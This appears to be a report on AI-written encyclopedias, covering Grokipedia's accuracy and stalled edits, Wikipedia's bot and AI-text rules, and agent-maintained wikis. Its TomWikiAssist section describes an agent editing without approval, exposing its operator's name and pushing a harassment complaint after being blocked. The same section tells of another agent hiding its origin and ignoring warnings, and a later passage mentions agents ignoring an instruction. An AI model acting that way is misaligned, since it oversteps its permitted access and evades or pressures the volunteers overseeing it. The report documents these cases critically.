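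Hadad and colleagues compared what people wanted to edit on the two sites, using 845 pages that had received at least two edits on each during Grokipedia's first weeks. Wikipedia's editors focused on topics in the news, such as the death of Dick Cheney, while Grokipedia's focused on Musk and his companies, Adolf Hitler, Vladimir Putin, climate change and COVID-19. They did not check whether the proposed edits were correct or whether Grok made good decisions about them.

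DiResta and Robertson found that 13 contributors made 42.6% of all human suggestions in their sample, nearly 40,000 in total. One of the 13 submitted more than 8,000. More than half of all contributors made only one suggestion.

### Five months without an editor

Decisions on suggested edits stopped on 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson, researchers at Georgetown and Stanford, noticed suggestions that had waited for more than six weeks. They first suspected that Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted a simple fact, that SpaceX had begun selling shares to the public. Other readers had already proposed the same update, but none of the requests received a decision.

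The two then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits. They found no decisions after late April on either popular or obscure pages, and 13,002 suggestions were still waiting. Junk suggestions probably didn't cause the halt, since 97% of the suggestions were labelled as updates to information and the system had been approving 76.5% of those. To check whether xAI was changing articles outside the public queue, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after decisions stopped. None of the pages' body text had changed.

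xAI did not announce the stop. A person with a mistake in their biography could still fill in the form, but no one and nothing was reading it.

The log of earlier decisions had also become unreliable. On 14 March, xAI appears to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia. Each suggestion was tied to a highlighted passage, and when that passage changed, the system relabelled many accepted edits as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". The Tow Center's archive shows ten early edits to the page on the actress Prunella Scales as approved. Nine later appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include the changes. An acceptance rate for Grok calculated from the live log will therefore be too low, and the 76.5% may itself be an underestimate.

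Between mid-January and early March, the site-wide feed of edits stopped working too. Readers can still see the suggestions on one page at a time, but outsiders can no longer easily follow activity across the whole site. On Wikipedia, anyone can inspect every change to an article and the discussion behind it.

According to *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), updates resumed in late September. That was about five months after the decisions stopped. It is unclear how much of the waiting queue Grok has since worked through.

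### How often it is wrong

*LLMPEDIA*, whose encyclopedia is written from a model's memory, comes closest to testing Grokipedia claim by claim. It took 1,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles that also existed on Grokipedia and had gpt-5-mini write its own versions without sources. A small model, gpt-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article, compared them with Wikipedia and with a set of approved websites, and marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking evidence. The articles written from memory scored as more factual than Grokipedia's.

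That is a poor result for an encyclopedia that can search the web, but the test may have been harder on Grokipedia. Ten claims cover much of a short article but very little of a 12,000-word one. If the claims from a long article include more obscure details, the evidence will more often omit them, leaving true claims unsupported. When the judge used Wikipedia as evidence, a claim that corrected a Wikipedia error would count as refuted. The judge was also weakest on "refuted", the most serious verdict. In a balanced sample of 99 claims, it marked 33 as refuted, while a human annotator marked only 24. The researchers were testing a system they had built themselves.

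Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and now teaches journalism at Duke University, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him, nearly six per thousand words. Seven were inventions, such as an award he never received. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had no errors. In a second Grokipedia article, Grok had merged him with a baseball player of the same name, and he gave up counting the errors.

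Adair also found the Wikipedia article incomplete. It described trivial events in his career, passed over larger ones and contained no criticism of his work. He thinks Grokipedia shows that AI is good at finding facts in obscure parts of the web, and that Wikipedia's editors could use it for that. His Grokipedia entry was also hard to use because it explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times.

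Other checks found a similar mixture. In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, New York Times reporter Savage (2026) calls the basic biography in his own entry accurate but describes false additions with a conservative slant. Wikipedia co-founder Sanger, in his review *Grokipedia*, traced several errors in the launch version to bad sources that Grok had repeated. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, found a false statement that her Stanford team had censored 22 million tweets. Grok had taken the claim from one of its sources.

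The most favourable and most informal check is a hobbyist's blog post, *Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse* (2025). It reports no outright inventions in the sections on the form's modern revival and calls them surprisingly accurate, though also "dangerously almost accurate".

These reviewers knew the facts, which makes their individual findings credible. But most are public figures who read an entry about themselves, and people are more likely to write about such an entry when it is bad, so their counts can't give an error rate for six million pages. A random sample of 300 claims, checked by people who didn't know which encyclopedia each came from, would be better evidence of Grokipedia's accuracy than all the similarity studies together.

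### Political framing

Musk started Grokipedia because he considers Wikipedia too liberal, so researchers have studied its politics more closely than the accuracy of its dates. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares the two sites' biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians.

For every sentence, a text classifier estimated the probabilities that the author supported conservatives and that the author supported liberals. A biography's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. On Wikipedia, for example, Ohio's governor Mike DeWine "signed the 'Heartbeat Bill'", an abortion law. Grokipedia's version of the sentence begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and its conservative probability is nearly 1, compared with nearly 0 for Wikipedia's.

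In February 2026, 89% of Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. For Democrats the average difference was only 0.001. Koch and Posztos explain the contrast with the politicians' voting records, which political scientists summarise as a score from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). For the 1,022 politicians with a score, they found

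shift to the right ≈ 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The biography of a Republican at 0.5 shifts about 0.18 to the right. A Democrat's has no net shift at −0.3 and shifts about 0.07 to the left at −0.6. Grokipedia's biographies are more partisan on both sides, with a smaller general shift to the right, possibly because Grok describes each politician as their supporters would. The pattern was almost the same in November, after the rewrite.

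The study found no sign that Grok favoured politicians whom Musk had helped. Biographies shifted by 0.172 for 27 Republicans in races where his political organisation had spent at least $100,000, and by 0.156 for 31 others in similar races. With groups this small, the study could have missed modest favouritism.

Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing one. The phrase about DeWine, for example, is accurate, because he has long opposed abortion. The lean is also measured relative to Wikipedia, so it can't show which site is closer to neutral. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which used models to audit 1,394 pairs of articles, cites earlier work that found mostly left-leaning framing on both sites, with Grokipedia somewhat further to the right.

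Framing can change a reader's impression without any false claims. Semafor's *Elon Musk launches ‘anti-woke’ online encyclopedia powered by AI* (2025) compares the Wikipedia and Grokipedia introductions on George Floyd, whom a police officer murdered in 2020. Wikipedia's focused on the murder and the protests, while Grokipedia's focused on Floyd's criminal record and the cost of the riots.

### The argument over the design

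Musk argues that Wikipedia's volunteers share a political outlook and rely on news media that share it too. He has called the site an "extension of legacy media propaganda". He says a model can read far more widely, correct Wikipedia's mistakes and add missing context. The practical part of this argument has some merit. Grok revised hundreds of thousands of articles before launch and answered suggestions in minutes, which no group of volunteers could do. Triedman and Mantzarlis found a page on a Canadian actress where Grok had turned one very long sentence listing her films into a readable summary and a table.

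In *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, McGrady (2025) objects to who controls the result. He studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and sees Grokipedia as a return to older encyclopedias, in which the owner decided what counted as neutral. He told CJR that it was "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". Mohammadi and Yasseri make the related point that Wikipedia is also biased, but its disputes are public and readers can join them, whereas a model settles them as it writes and leaves no record.

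The evidence supports the second criticism better than any claim that Musk dictates the content. Outsiders can't see Grok's instructions, and CJR cites a New York Times analysis which found that Musk had changed the chatbot's answers on particular subjects. Yet the study of politicians' biographies found no favouritism towards his allies. DiResta and Robertson documented simpler problems that are harder to dispute. By the time they wrote, the only editor had been inactive for more than three months, its record of past decisions had changed, and readers had no one to ask. They still describe many of the articles as thorough and well structured, and think an AI-assisted encyclopedia could cover more subjects in more depth, especially with people involved.

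Competition may have helped Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. After Grokipedia launched, biographies with a counterpart there received more views and more human edits, and editing increased more where the two articles differed more.

### When other AI systems cite Grokipedia

In January 2026, The Guardian reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 often cited Grokipedia. A March analysis by Ahrefs, which tracks web searches, found about 356,000 citations to Grokipedia across AI systems, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia and the risks of invented knowledge* reports Yasseri's warning that such citations could reinforce existing errors because "fluency is easily mistaken for reliability".

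An agent that drafts from the web can repeat an error that Grok introduced into a Grokipedia page, such as the award Adair never won. It can also repeat old information as current. Throughout the summer of 2026, the SpaceX page didn't mention the share sale and had no notice that nobody was updating it.

The third mistake is to treat agreement between Grokipedia and Wikipedia as confirmation. On a copied page, both sites have the same text, so they are one source. An agent won't learn this from the reference list, since only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations at launch pointed to Wikipedia or its sister sites. The footer does show that a page was copied, but the page on the Mejia power station didn't have one. Without it, an agent would have to compare the wording of the two articles.

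An operator can still let an agent use Grokipedia to find leads, if the agent opens the cited source and cites that instead. An operator who wants to keep agents off the site should block it in the search tool rather than just telling agents to avoid it, since some agents in the Wiki Live Challenge ignored a similar instruction.

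## Wikipedia's rules for AI agents and AI text

Grok makes the final decision on every Grokipedia edit, but English Wikipedia gives language models almost no part in writing its articles. Wikipedia's bot rules, which date from the early 2000s, apply to any program that edits automatically. Its rules on AI text took their present form in 2026 and apply whether a person or a program submits the text. Volunteers wrote both sets of rules. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, says it does not determine editorial policies, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026).

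### How a bot gets approval

Wikipedia's bot policy requires a bot to be harmless and useful, to have approval and to use its own account. It also requires responsible operation, which in practice means that a person answers for what the bot does. Approval usually goes like this:

1. The operator files a public request that describes the task, the pages it will affect and how fast the bot will edit.
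2. Other editors ask questions or object.
3. The Bot Approvals Group, a group of volunteers with technical experience, allows a short trial.
4. The group looks at the trial edits and approves the task, rejects it or asks for changes.
5. The operator watches for complaints and fixes faults. A substantially different task needs a new request.

The procedure suits scripts that make repetitive edits. Suppose a bot replaces an old railway template with a new one on 4,000 pages. Fifty trial edits will show most of what can go wrong, because the other 3,950 edits are nearly the same. If the bot fails on pages with two templates, the operator can correct the script and run it again.

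An agent that chooses its own topics as it goes along has no such boundary, so its operator can't describe its task precisely. Fifty good edits to articles on bridges are weak evidence of how well it will write the biography of a living person. Even if all its edits were of one kind, 50 without an error would show only that the error rate was below about 6%, by the rule for sample audits given earlier.

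Speed is also a weaker warning sign. Rambot's thousands of articles a day were easy to notice, but an agent can make just a few edits in an evening, as a person would, so it is hard to notice that the account belongs to an agent. The policy still applies to it, because it covers all automated editing, including programs that only assist a person.

### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent. Gizmodo reports that he thought Wikipedia lacked important material and that his agent could do a decent job of adding it. According to the agent's blog, Jacobs told it to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles itself and published its changes without human approval.

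The agent wrote several new articles. It listed Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight in a post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. The fullest account of the case, The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, calls the Long Bets article a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one.

Volunteers who review new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. ForkLog names SecretSpectre as the editor who first noticed the account. The agent soon admitted that it was an AI agent built with Anthropic's Claude and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own. It also wrote in a notice on its user page, "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add."

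Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running a bot without approval. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked on the account's talk page what the agent was for, since blocked accounts can usually still write there. The agent answered at length the next day and named its supposed operator. This put editors in a difficult position, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing an editor's identity and they could not tell whether the name was right. Editors also tried to disable the agent, with mixed results.

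The agent then posted a complaint on its talk page accusing an editor of incivility and harassment. It argued that asking who its operator was amounted to a personal attack on him. The block kept it from filing the complaint on the usual noticeboard, so it asked an uninvolved editor to file one on its behalf. After that it lost access to its talk page as well.

In a blog post dated 12 March, *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) called the block fair but objected that editors had asked about its operator and barely mentioned its edits. The agent also posted about the dispute on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" writing about the experience, so these posts are weak evidence of what the agent would do unprompted.

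The agent's post says it had been editing "for weeks", but The Wikipedian dates its first edits to the same week volunteers flagged it. Lebleu blocked the account about two weeks before Wikipedia's general ban on AI text, although Gizmodo discusses the two together. The block relied on the older bot rules, which would have applied even if every article had been accurate. Neither Gizmodo nor The Wikipedian reports that anyone compared the agent's claims with its sources, so the quality of its work remains unknown.

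Soon afterwards, on 19 March, editors reported another account, HermeneuticMind, that was adding AI-generated text to a range of articles. It ignored warnings and hid its origin by routing its traffic through home internet connections. Editors blocked it too. Lebleu said they had been lucky that TomWikiAssist, by contrast, had told them what it was.

Editors had been discussing agents since mid-February, in a thread that drew more than 140 comments. Some thought the existing rule against "bot-like" editing was enough. One pointed out that whether an account belonged to an agent or to a person pretending to be one made no practical difference, since editors would respond the same way. The same editor guessed that anyone in the thread could build an agent that edited undetected.

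### From speedy deletion to a general ban

Wikipedia tightened its rules on AI text in several steps:

| Date | Change on English Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Administrators may quickly delete some unreviewed AI-written articles |
| 24 November 2025 | A guideline advises against generating new articles from scratch |
| 5 December 2025 | A filter starts to look for possible AI-generated text in edits |
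| 20 March 2026 | A new guideline prohibits generating or rewriting any article text |
| By June 2026 | Editors may remove a known AI user's edits without reviewing each one |
| 16 September 2026 | A filter starts to look for citations that may come from AI tools |
| 24 September 2026 | The visual editor starts to warn people who paste text from a chatbot |

Editors normally discuss a proposed deletion for seven days, as Heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains. An August 2025 rule lets an administrator skip the discussion if an article shows signs that nobody reviewed it before it was submitted. One sign is a chatbot's message to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Another is a citation to a paper that doesn't exist or is unrelated to the subject. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*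 gives the example of beetle research cited in a computer science article. Heise calls the criterion A9, but Wikipedia's pages list it as G15.

404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument for the rule, which is that editors need to be able to delete bogus articles as quickly as people can generate them. But the rule covers only careless submissions. An operator can remove a stray chatbot phrase in seconds, and a claim that cites a real, relevant paper will pass even if the paper doesn't support it. Wikipedia's information page on large language models says the rule's conditions rarely apply.

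Under the November guideline, language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The guideline did not address using a model to rewrite an existing article or add paragraphs to it. It was the rule on AI text in force when TomWikiAssist wrote its articles.

Lebleu proposed a broader rule with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of editors who find and repair AI-written text. Earlier proposals had divided the community, but Lebleu told 404 Media that "the mood was shifting", according to *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) in Wikipedia's own newspaper. One reason was workload, and an editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* describes more and more reports to administrators about language models, and editors "being overwhelmed".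 *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change.

### The two exceptions

Since 20 March 2026, a Wikipedia guideline has prohibited using large language models to generate or rewrite article text, with exceptions for copyediting and translation.

Editors may ask a model to suggest corrections to their own writing and accept some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content. The first version of the guideline allowed "refinements". By 27 March the text said "basic copyedits", as Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) shows. The change closed a gap, because an editor could have called a completely rephrased paragraph refined. The information page limits basic copyediting to matters such as spelling, punctuation and formatting,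 plus a few minor style changes, such as splitting a very long sentence. Anything that requires fundamental rephrasing counts as rewriting, which the ban covers.

The guideline also warns that a model can go beyond the request and change the meaning, so that the source no longer supports the sentence. An editor who reviews only the grammar will miss such a change.

The translation exception covers bringing an article from another language's Wikipedia into English, under a separate guideline. Roth reports in *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* that the editor must know the original language well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate. The editor can therefore catch the model's translation errors, but this check doesn't cover errors in the original article.

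According to the information page, editors may still ask a model to find repetition in a long article, spot places where the infobox conflicts with the text, or suggest topics. The editor must check the model's suggestions and write any new text. Editors may not paste a model's output into a draft to work on later.

Each language edition makes its own rules, so an operator whose agent works in several languages has to check the rules of each one. German Wikipedia decided on its ban in February 2026, a month before the English one, with almost two-thirds of participants in favour, according to Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Support was much less one-sided than in the English discussion. Like the English rule, the German one expressly forbids articles generated with language models but makes an exception for machine translation.

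### Who has to do the checking

Before the ban, editors generally had to say what was wrong with a doubtful paragraph to remove it. According to the information page, they can now act without identifying a particular false or unsupported sentence if it is certain or nearly certain that a model wrote the text. Whoever adds or restores the text must show that it meets Wikipedia's standards. The page explains Wikipedia's practice but isn't a binding rule.

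Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content goes further and lets editors treat a series of contributions as a group. They can undo a person's edits to existing pages without reviewing each one, and nominate for deletion any page on which that person was the only significant contributor. An administrator can delete such a page after five days if nobody objects. One of these conditions has to hold first:

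- The contributor is under a block for AI use.
- The contributor is inactive, with no more than five article edits in the past 30 days.
- The contributor admits using AI and agrees to the cleanup.
- Editors agree on a noticeboard that removal is appropriate.

The edits must also match, in timing and pattern, other edits that editors think a model very likely wrote. The guideline treats edits from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as very unlikely to be AI-generated. A blocked contributor must have had time to appeal, usually about a week.

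Suppose an account has made 200 suspect edits, and checking each one against its sources takes ten minutes. A full review would take more than 33 hours, while a single noticeboard discussion could settle whether to remove them all. Mass removal will also delete some accurate edits. Any editor can restore these, but must check the content and sources closely and take responsibility for the result. The checking then falls to someone who thinks the text is worth keeping, instead of to whichever volunteer happens to find it.

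### Recognising AI text

All of these rules depend on knowing that a model wrote the text, and editors often can't be sure. The March guideline warns that some people write like language models, so style alone doesn't justify sanctions. It advises editors to consider whether the text follows Wikipedia's content policies and to look at the person's other recent edits.

Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* also tells editors not to trust their own impressions too much. It cites research in which heavy users of language models could tell whether an article was AI-generated about 90% of the time. As with a checking agent's flags, though, the share of correct accusations depends on how common AI text is. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that AI had helped to write about 5% of 3,000 new Wikipedia articles from August 2024. If an editor who is right 90% of the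 time, for both human and AI text, examined 1,000 such articles, the result would be:

| | Tagged as AI | Not tagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Human-written | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 tags, or 32%, would be correct. If the same editor checks articles that are already under suspicion, and half of them are AI-written, 90% of the tags will be correct. Style is therefore a reasonable way to decide which pages to look at first, but an editor needs other evidence, such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist, before accusing anyone.

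Software now helps detect possible AI use. Wikipedia's edit filter compares each edit with a list of conditions and can log it or stop it. Since December 2025 it has included a filter for possible AI-generated text, and in September 2026 editors added one for citations that may come from AI tools. The visual editor also shows a warning when someone pastes text that still carries hidden data from a major chatbot. This warning was scheduled to start in the other language editions on 8 October 2026.

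The warning may help people who don't know the rules. It won't affect an agent that writes directly through Wikipedia's programming interface, or a person who strips the hidden data first. The warning has been on English Wikipedia for two weeks, which is too short a time to measure its effect. A count of warnings would be a poor measure, because fewer warnings could mean that people had stopped pasting AI text or that they had learned to avoid the warning. Editors would learn more by checking random samples of new articles from before and after the warning was introduced.

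### Wiki Education's check of student articles

Wiki Education, a non-profit that teaches students and other newcomers to edit Wikipedia, has looked for AI text in its participants' work. In the first half of 2025, its staff found more and more text with signs of AI, such as bold words or bulleted lists in odd places. They spot-checked citations at the time, mainly to make sure the sources existed.

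The organisation's January 2026 report, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, describes a larger check. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text, flagged 178 of 3,078 articles, or about 6%. Staff then reviewed the flagged articles. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, about 30 of the 178 would be false alarms. The 6% also excludes any AI text that Pangram missed.

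Wiki Education found that AI text often failed verification, meaning that the cited sources did not contain the information. Checking only that a source exists would miss this.

In response, Wiki Education warned participants not to paste a model's output into Wikipedia or use models to create new articles. But its training module suggests using a model to identify gaps in an article and find relevant sources, leaving the student to read the sources and write the text.

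### The argument over banning AI text

Supporters of the ban argue mainly that AI text takes too much work to clean up. Wikipedia depends on an informal agreement that contributors put effort into their edits so that others don't have to repair them. Using a model undermines this agreement, because it can produce in minutes an article that takes a volunteer hours to check. Lebleu told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption than a person using the same models.

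Some editors also value human authorship for its own sake. Barkeep49, who wrote an early essay on the challenges AI would bring to Wikipedia, told Adair that Wikipedians care that people write the content. Better models would weaken the argument about cost but not this one. David Lovett, another experienced editor, thinks the guideline isn't strict enough.

Jacobs called the block of his agent an "overreaction". The agent argued that its edits were accurate and sourced, and that editors should have discussed the edits instead of asking who had made them. In 2023, well before this case, longtime Wikipedians Richard Knipel and Andrew Lih worried that Wikipedia was reflexively rejecting the technology and losing its bold early spirit. The community rejected a ban that year as too harsh. Knipel had used ChatGPT to draft the article "Artwork title" in December 2022, and a version of it survives.

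WikiCrow provides better evidence for judging text by its quality, since its statements about human genes had supporting citations more often than Wikipedia's own. The March guideline would keep out those articles along with the bad ones. But it took four outside experts to establish the WikiCrow result, and Jacobs offered no comparable check of his agent's work. If Wikipedia judged every submission on its merits, volunteers would have to do such checks for anyone with an agent, including operators who had never read their agent's articles.

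The rules already let editors judge text partly by its quality, since an editor can restore removed text after checking it. For a fair test of the ban, people would check the claims in a random sample of removed edits and count both the errors that the removal prevented and the accurate claims that readers lost.

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, would let agents alert editors to niche news they might otherwise miss, but would not let them edit articles directly. In June 2026 he said that newer models invented things less often but that the problem was still "very, very bad", according to AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*. Wikipedia's volunteers make its rules, so this is his own view.

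An agent of this kind might detect that a small town has elected a new mayor and send editors a link to the local newspaper. A false alarm would waste an editor's time but wouldn't mislead readers. If the agent posted its alerts on Wikipedia, it would probably still need bot approval, but its operator could describe the task in a sentence and the Bot Approvals Group could test the agent on a few dozen alerts.

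## Keeping an agent-written wiki current

When a small town elects a new mayor, its encyclopedia article needs updating, and the articles on the old mayor, the new mayor and the county may too. On Wikipedia, volunteers make these updates when they notice the news. An agent-written wiki has few or no volunteers, so its operator has to decide how the agents will learn of changes and which pages they will revise.

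A page that was correct when published can become wrong later, so checking it before publication isn't enough. The facts may change, or a journal may retract a paper that the page cites. A new page may contradict an old one that the agent never opened. An agent may also use an earlier page as a source and copy its mistakes into later ones, or introduce an error into a correct sentence while updating the rest of the page.

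### The LLM wiki pattern

The best-known design for a wiki that an agent maintains is *LLM Wiki* (Karpathy, 2026). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, published it on 4 April 2026 as a short description that people can paste into their own agent, which then helps them build a version for their subject. The design has three layers:

- The sources are documents that a person collects, such as papers and news stories. The agent reads them but never changes them.
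- The wiki is a folder of linked text files. The agent writes and revises them, and the person mostly just reads.
- The rules file tells the agent how to organise pages and what steps to follow. The person and the agent revise it together as they learn what works.

A chatbot with uploaded documents usually searches them again for every question and doesn't save what it finds. In an LLM wiki, the agent combines the documents once and stores the result, which it can then use to answer later questions.

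The agent has three jobs. When the person adds a source, the agent summarises it, revises the pages it affects (often 10 to 15), and updates an index and a dated log. When the person asks a question, the agent finds the relevant pages through the index and answers with citations. Now and then, the agent also cleans up the wiki by looking for contradictions, claims that newer sources have made out of date, pages that no other page links to, and topics that lack a page. Karpathy calls this "lint", after the programs that look for likely faults in code.

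Karpathy argues that people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the value, and that an agent reduces the work of upkeep to almost nothing. He offers no measurements, and his own habits suggest that more work remains. He prefers to add one source at a time, read the summaries and check the updates. If a source changes 15 pages and he spends two minutes on each, that takes half an hour per source. This adds up to 50 hours for 100 sources, which is about the size at which he says a simple index still works well. An owner who adds sources in batches without reading the updates saves those hours but doesn't know what the agent changed.

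### A month with an LLM wiki

In *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, describes using a wiki written by Claude. He gave Claude the newsletter's whole archive to turn into pages on people, companies and ideas. Each morning he saves a selection of news stories, and a script determines where they belong in the wiki. In August 2026, just over a month after he started, the wiki had more than 1,440 pages, including one on Meta of over 12,000 words.

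He found it the most useful thing he had tried that year, especially for stories that changed every few days, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But he reports "more or less constant maintenance". Pages grow too long and need condensing, and bugs stop one process or another. He disliked Claude's compressed style so much that he had another model rewrite much of the system. Before he writes or speaks about a story, he opens the original sources to check that the wiki's version isn't invented.

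That last habit makes the wiki safe for him, but it wouldn't protect readers of a public encyclopedia, who seldom open sources. *Knowledge Compounding* (2026) reviews the code of several open versions of Karpathy's design and rates them as prototypes for personal use, which supports the impression that the technology is immature.

### Longterm Wiki

Longterm Wiki is a public example from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small non-profit that built software for forecasting and estimation. Claude writes all of its pages through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The pages cover AI safety, organisations and funders, and are meant to give roughly the median view among longtermists, people who give great weight to the long-run future. No single document records a median view, so a checking agent can't compare it with a source.

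The founder's main warning is that Claude estimates many of the wiki's percentages and letter grades, so one without a citation may well be a guess. An uncited number is also harder to keep current, because it has no source whose revision could show that it is out of date. Readers can easily miss the warning, since the founder suggests they ask their own language model to search and summarise the wiki, and that model may present a guess as a finding.

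Every page has an importance rating, which could help an operator decide which pages to update first, but a high rating doesn't mean the page is accurate. When Claude grades the quality of something a Claude model wrote, self-preference could raise the grade.

The wiki also publishes checks of its citations. On 3 April 2026, Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, checked a footnote to Longterm Wiki's *Reducing Hallucinations in AI-Generated Wiki Content* and rated the claim partly supported, with 85% confidence. In its explanation, Haiku wrote that the source did not mention a 40% drop in GPT-4's factual errors after a kind of training, and then, in the same sentence, that it did. One confused verdict can't establish an error rate, but it shows the value of publishing the explanation, since a reader who saw only "partial, 85%" would have had no reason to doubt the verdict. The date of the check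 is also useful because the source may have changed since.

The human role is to choose and refine topics, take requests and comments from readers, and set the direction. The founder estimated that a basic page costs about $3–6 to create and a better one perhaps $10–30. No figure for maintaining pages is available. If regenerating a page costs as much as creating it, refreshing 1,000 basic pages would cost $3,000–6,000 each time, or $36,000–72,000 a year if done monthly. An operator on a small budget would have to update only the pages that need it.

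A wiki with one owner also depends on that person staying. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, the founder announced a move to Google DeepMind, partly because of limited computing budgets. The move left QURI without full-time staff. The announcement lists three projects that will keep running and two that will close, but it doesn't list Longterm Wiki, which the founder had earlier described as something between an official wiki and a personal project. The wiki's future upkeep is therefore unclear, and as with Grokipedia's unannounced stop, readers who arrive from a search engine may not know this.

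### Replacing a fact that has changed

Suppose a newspaper reports the opening of a steel arch bridge 20 metres longer than any other in the country. The agent will probably write a page for it. But the newspaper may not mention the previous record holder, whose page still describes it as the longest. To correct the old page, the agent has to work out which existing claims the new fact makes false.

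Models often fail to replace outdated information. *STALE* (2026) tests the memories that AI assistants keep about their users, with 400 scenarios in which a new fact implicitly contradicts an old one. Models could recognise that a memory was outdated and still not use the new information. They also tended to accept questions that assumed the outdated fact, and had particular trouble when one change made several other facts wrong. They performed substantially better with a method that resolves conflicts when a new fact enters the memory, not when someone later asks about it. This is a reason for a wiki's agents to search for affected pages as soon as a source arrives.

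Overwriting an old fact can also do harm. An article on a town should name the new mayor but keep the previous one, with dates. *PACMI* (2026) compares ways of updating an agent's memory. When a model rewrote stored facts in place, the system identified every directly outdated fact but answered only 42% of questions about earlier values correctly, mainly because those values were no longer stored.

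*PACMI* also proposes a method that warns the model when a question rests on something no longer true, such as "How long has Smith been mayor?" after Smith has left office. The method made 3 errors on 300 questions, against 29 for the best alternative, and all of the difference came from questions with an outdated premise. These are small tests of assistants' memories, not of encyclopedias, but the lesson about overwriting applies easily to a wiki. An agent can add "until 2026" to the old mayor's entry instead of deleting the name. Karpathy's design keeps old versions of each file, so an owner can recover a lost fact, but only if somebody notices it is missing.

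### Contradictions between pages

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Wikipedia contradicts itself. Finding contradictions takes more searching than checking a citation. A checker can stop at the first passage that supports a claim, but it has to keep searching for contradictions because a single conflicting passage anywhere in the encyclopedia is enough to create one.

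For example, one Wikipedia article says that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. A checker that found only one of these dates would have approved it.

The researchers built CLAIRE, an agent that alternates between searching Wikipedia and judging what it has found. It also gathers details to distinguish people or places with similar names, and explains technical terms to its user. They applied it to 700 facts drawn at random from the 1 November 2024 version of English Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed 23 as real contradictions, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The true rate is probably higher, because nobody checked the 656 facts that CLAIRE did not flag.

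If 3.3% of claims conflict with something elsewhere on Wikipedia, an article with 150 claims would have about five such conflicts. Some may not be errors in the article, because the other passage may be the wrong one, or the two may use different definitions. The rate was highest in articles on history and lower in mathematics and technology. Semnani and colleagues give rates of 5.6% to 17.7% for these subjects, all well above the overall figure. These rates may therefore count something different, and only the ranking seems safe to use.

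In a larger collection of confirmed contradictions, 54.7% were conflicts between numbers. In 42% of those, the two numbers differed by exactly one, and they were often years. Such conflicts are easy to overlook, since 1931 and 1932 both look plausible.

Software can't yet detect contradictions reliably on its own. On a test set labelled by people, CLAIRE's scores ranked a contradicted fact above a consistent one 75.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. CLAIRE works better as an aid to editors. Eight experienced editors each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another with any other tools they liked. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. The researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain on an ordinary page could be smaller.

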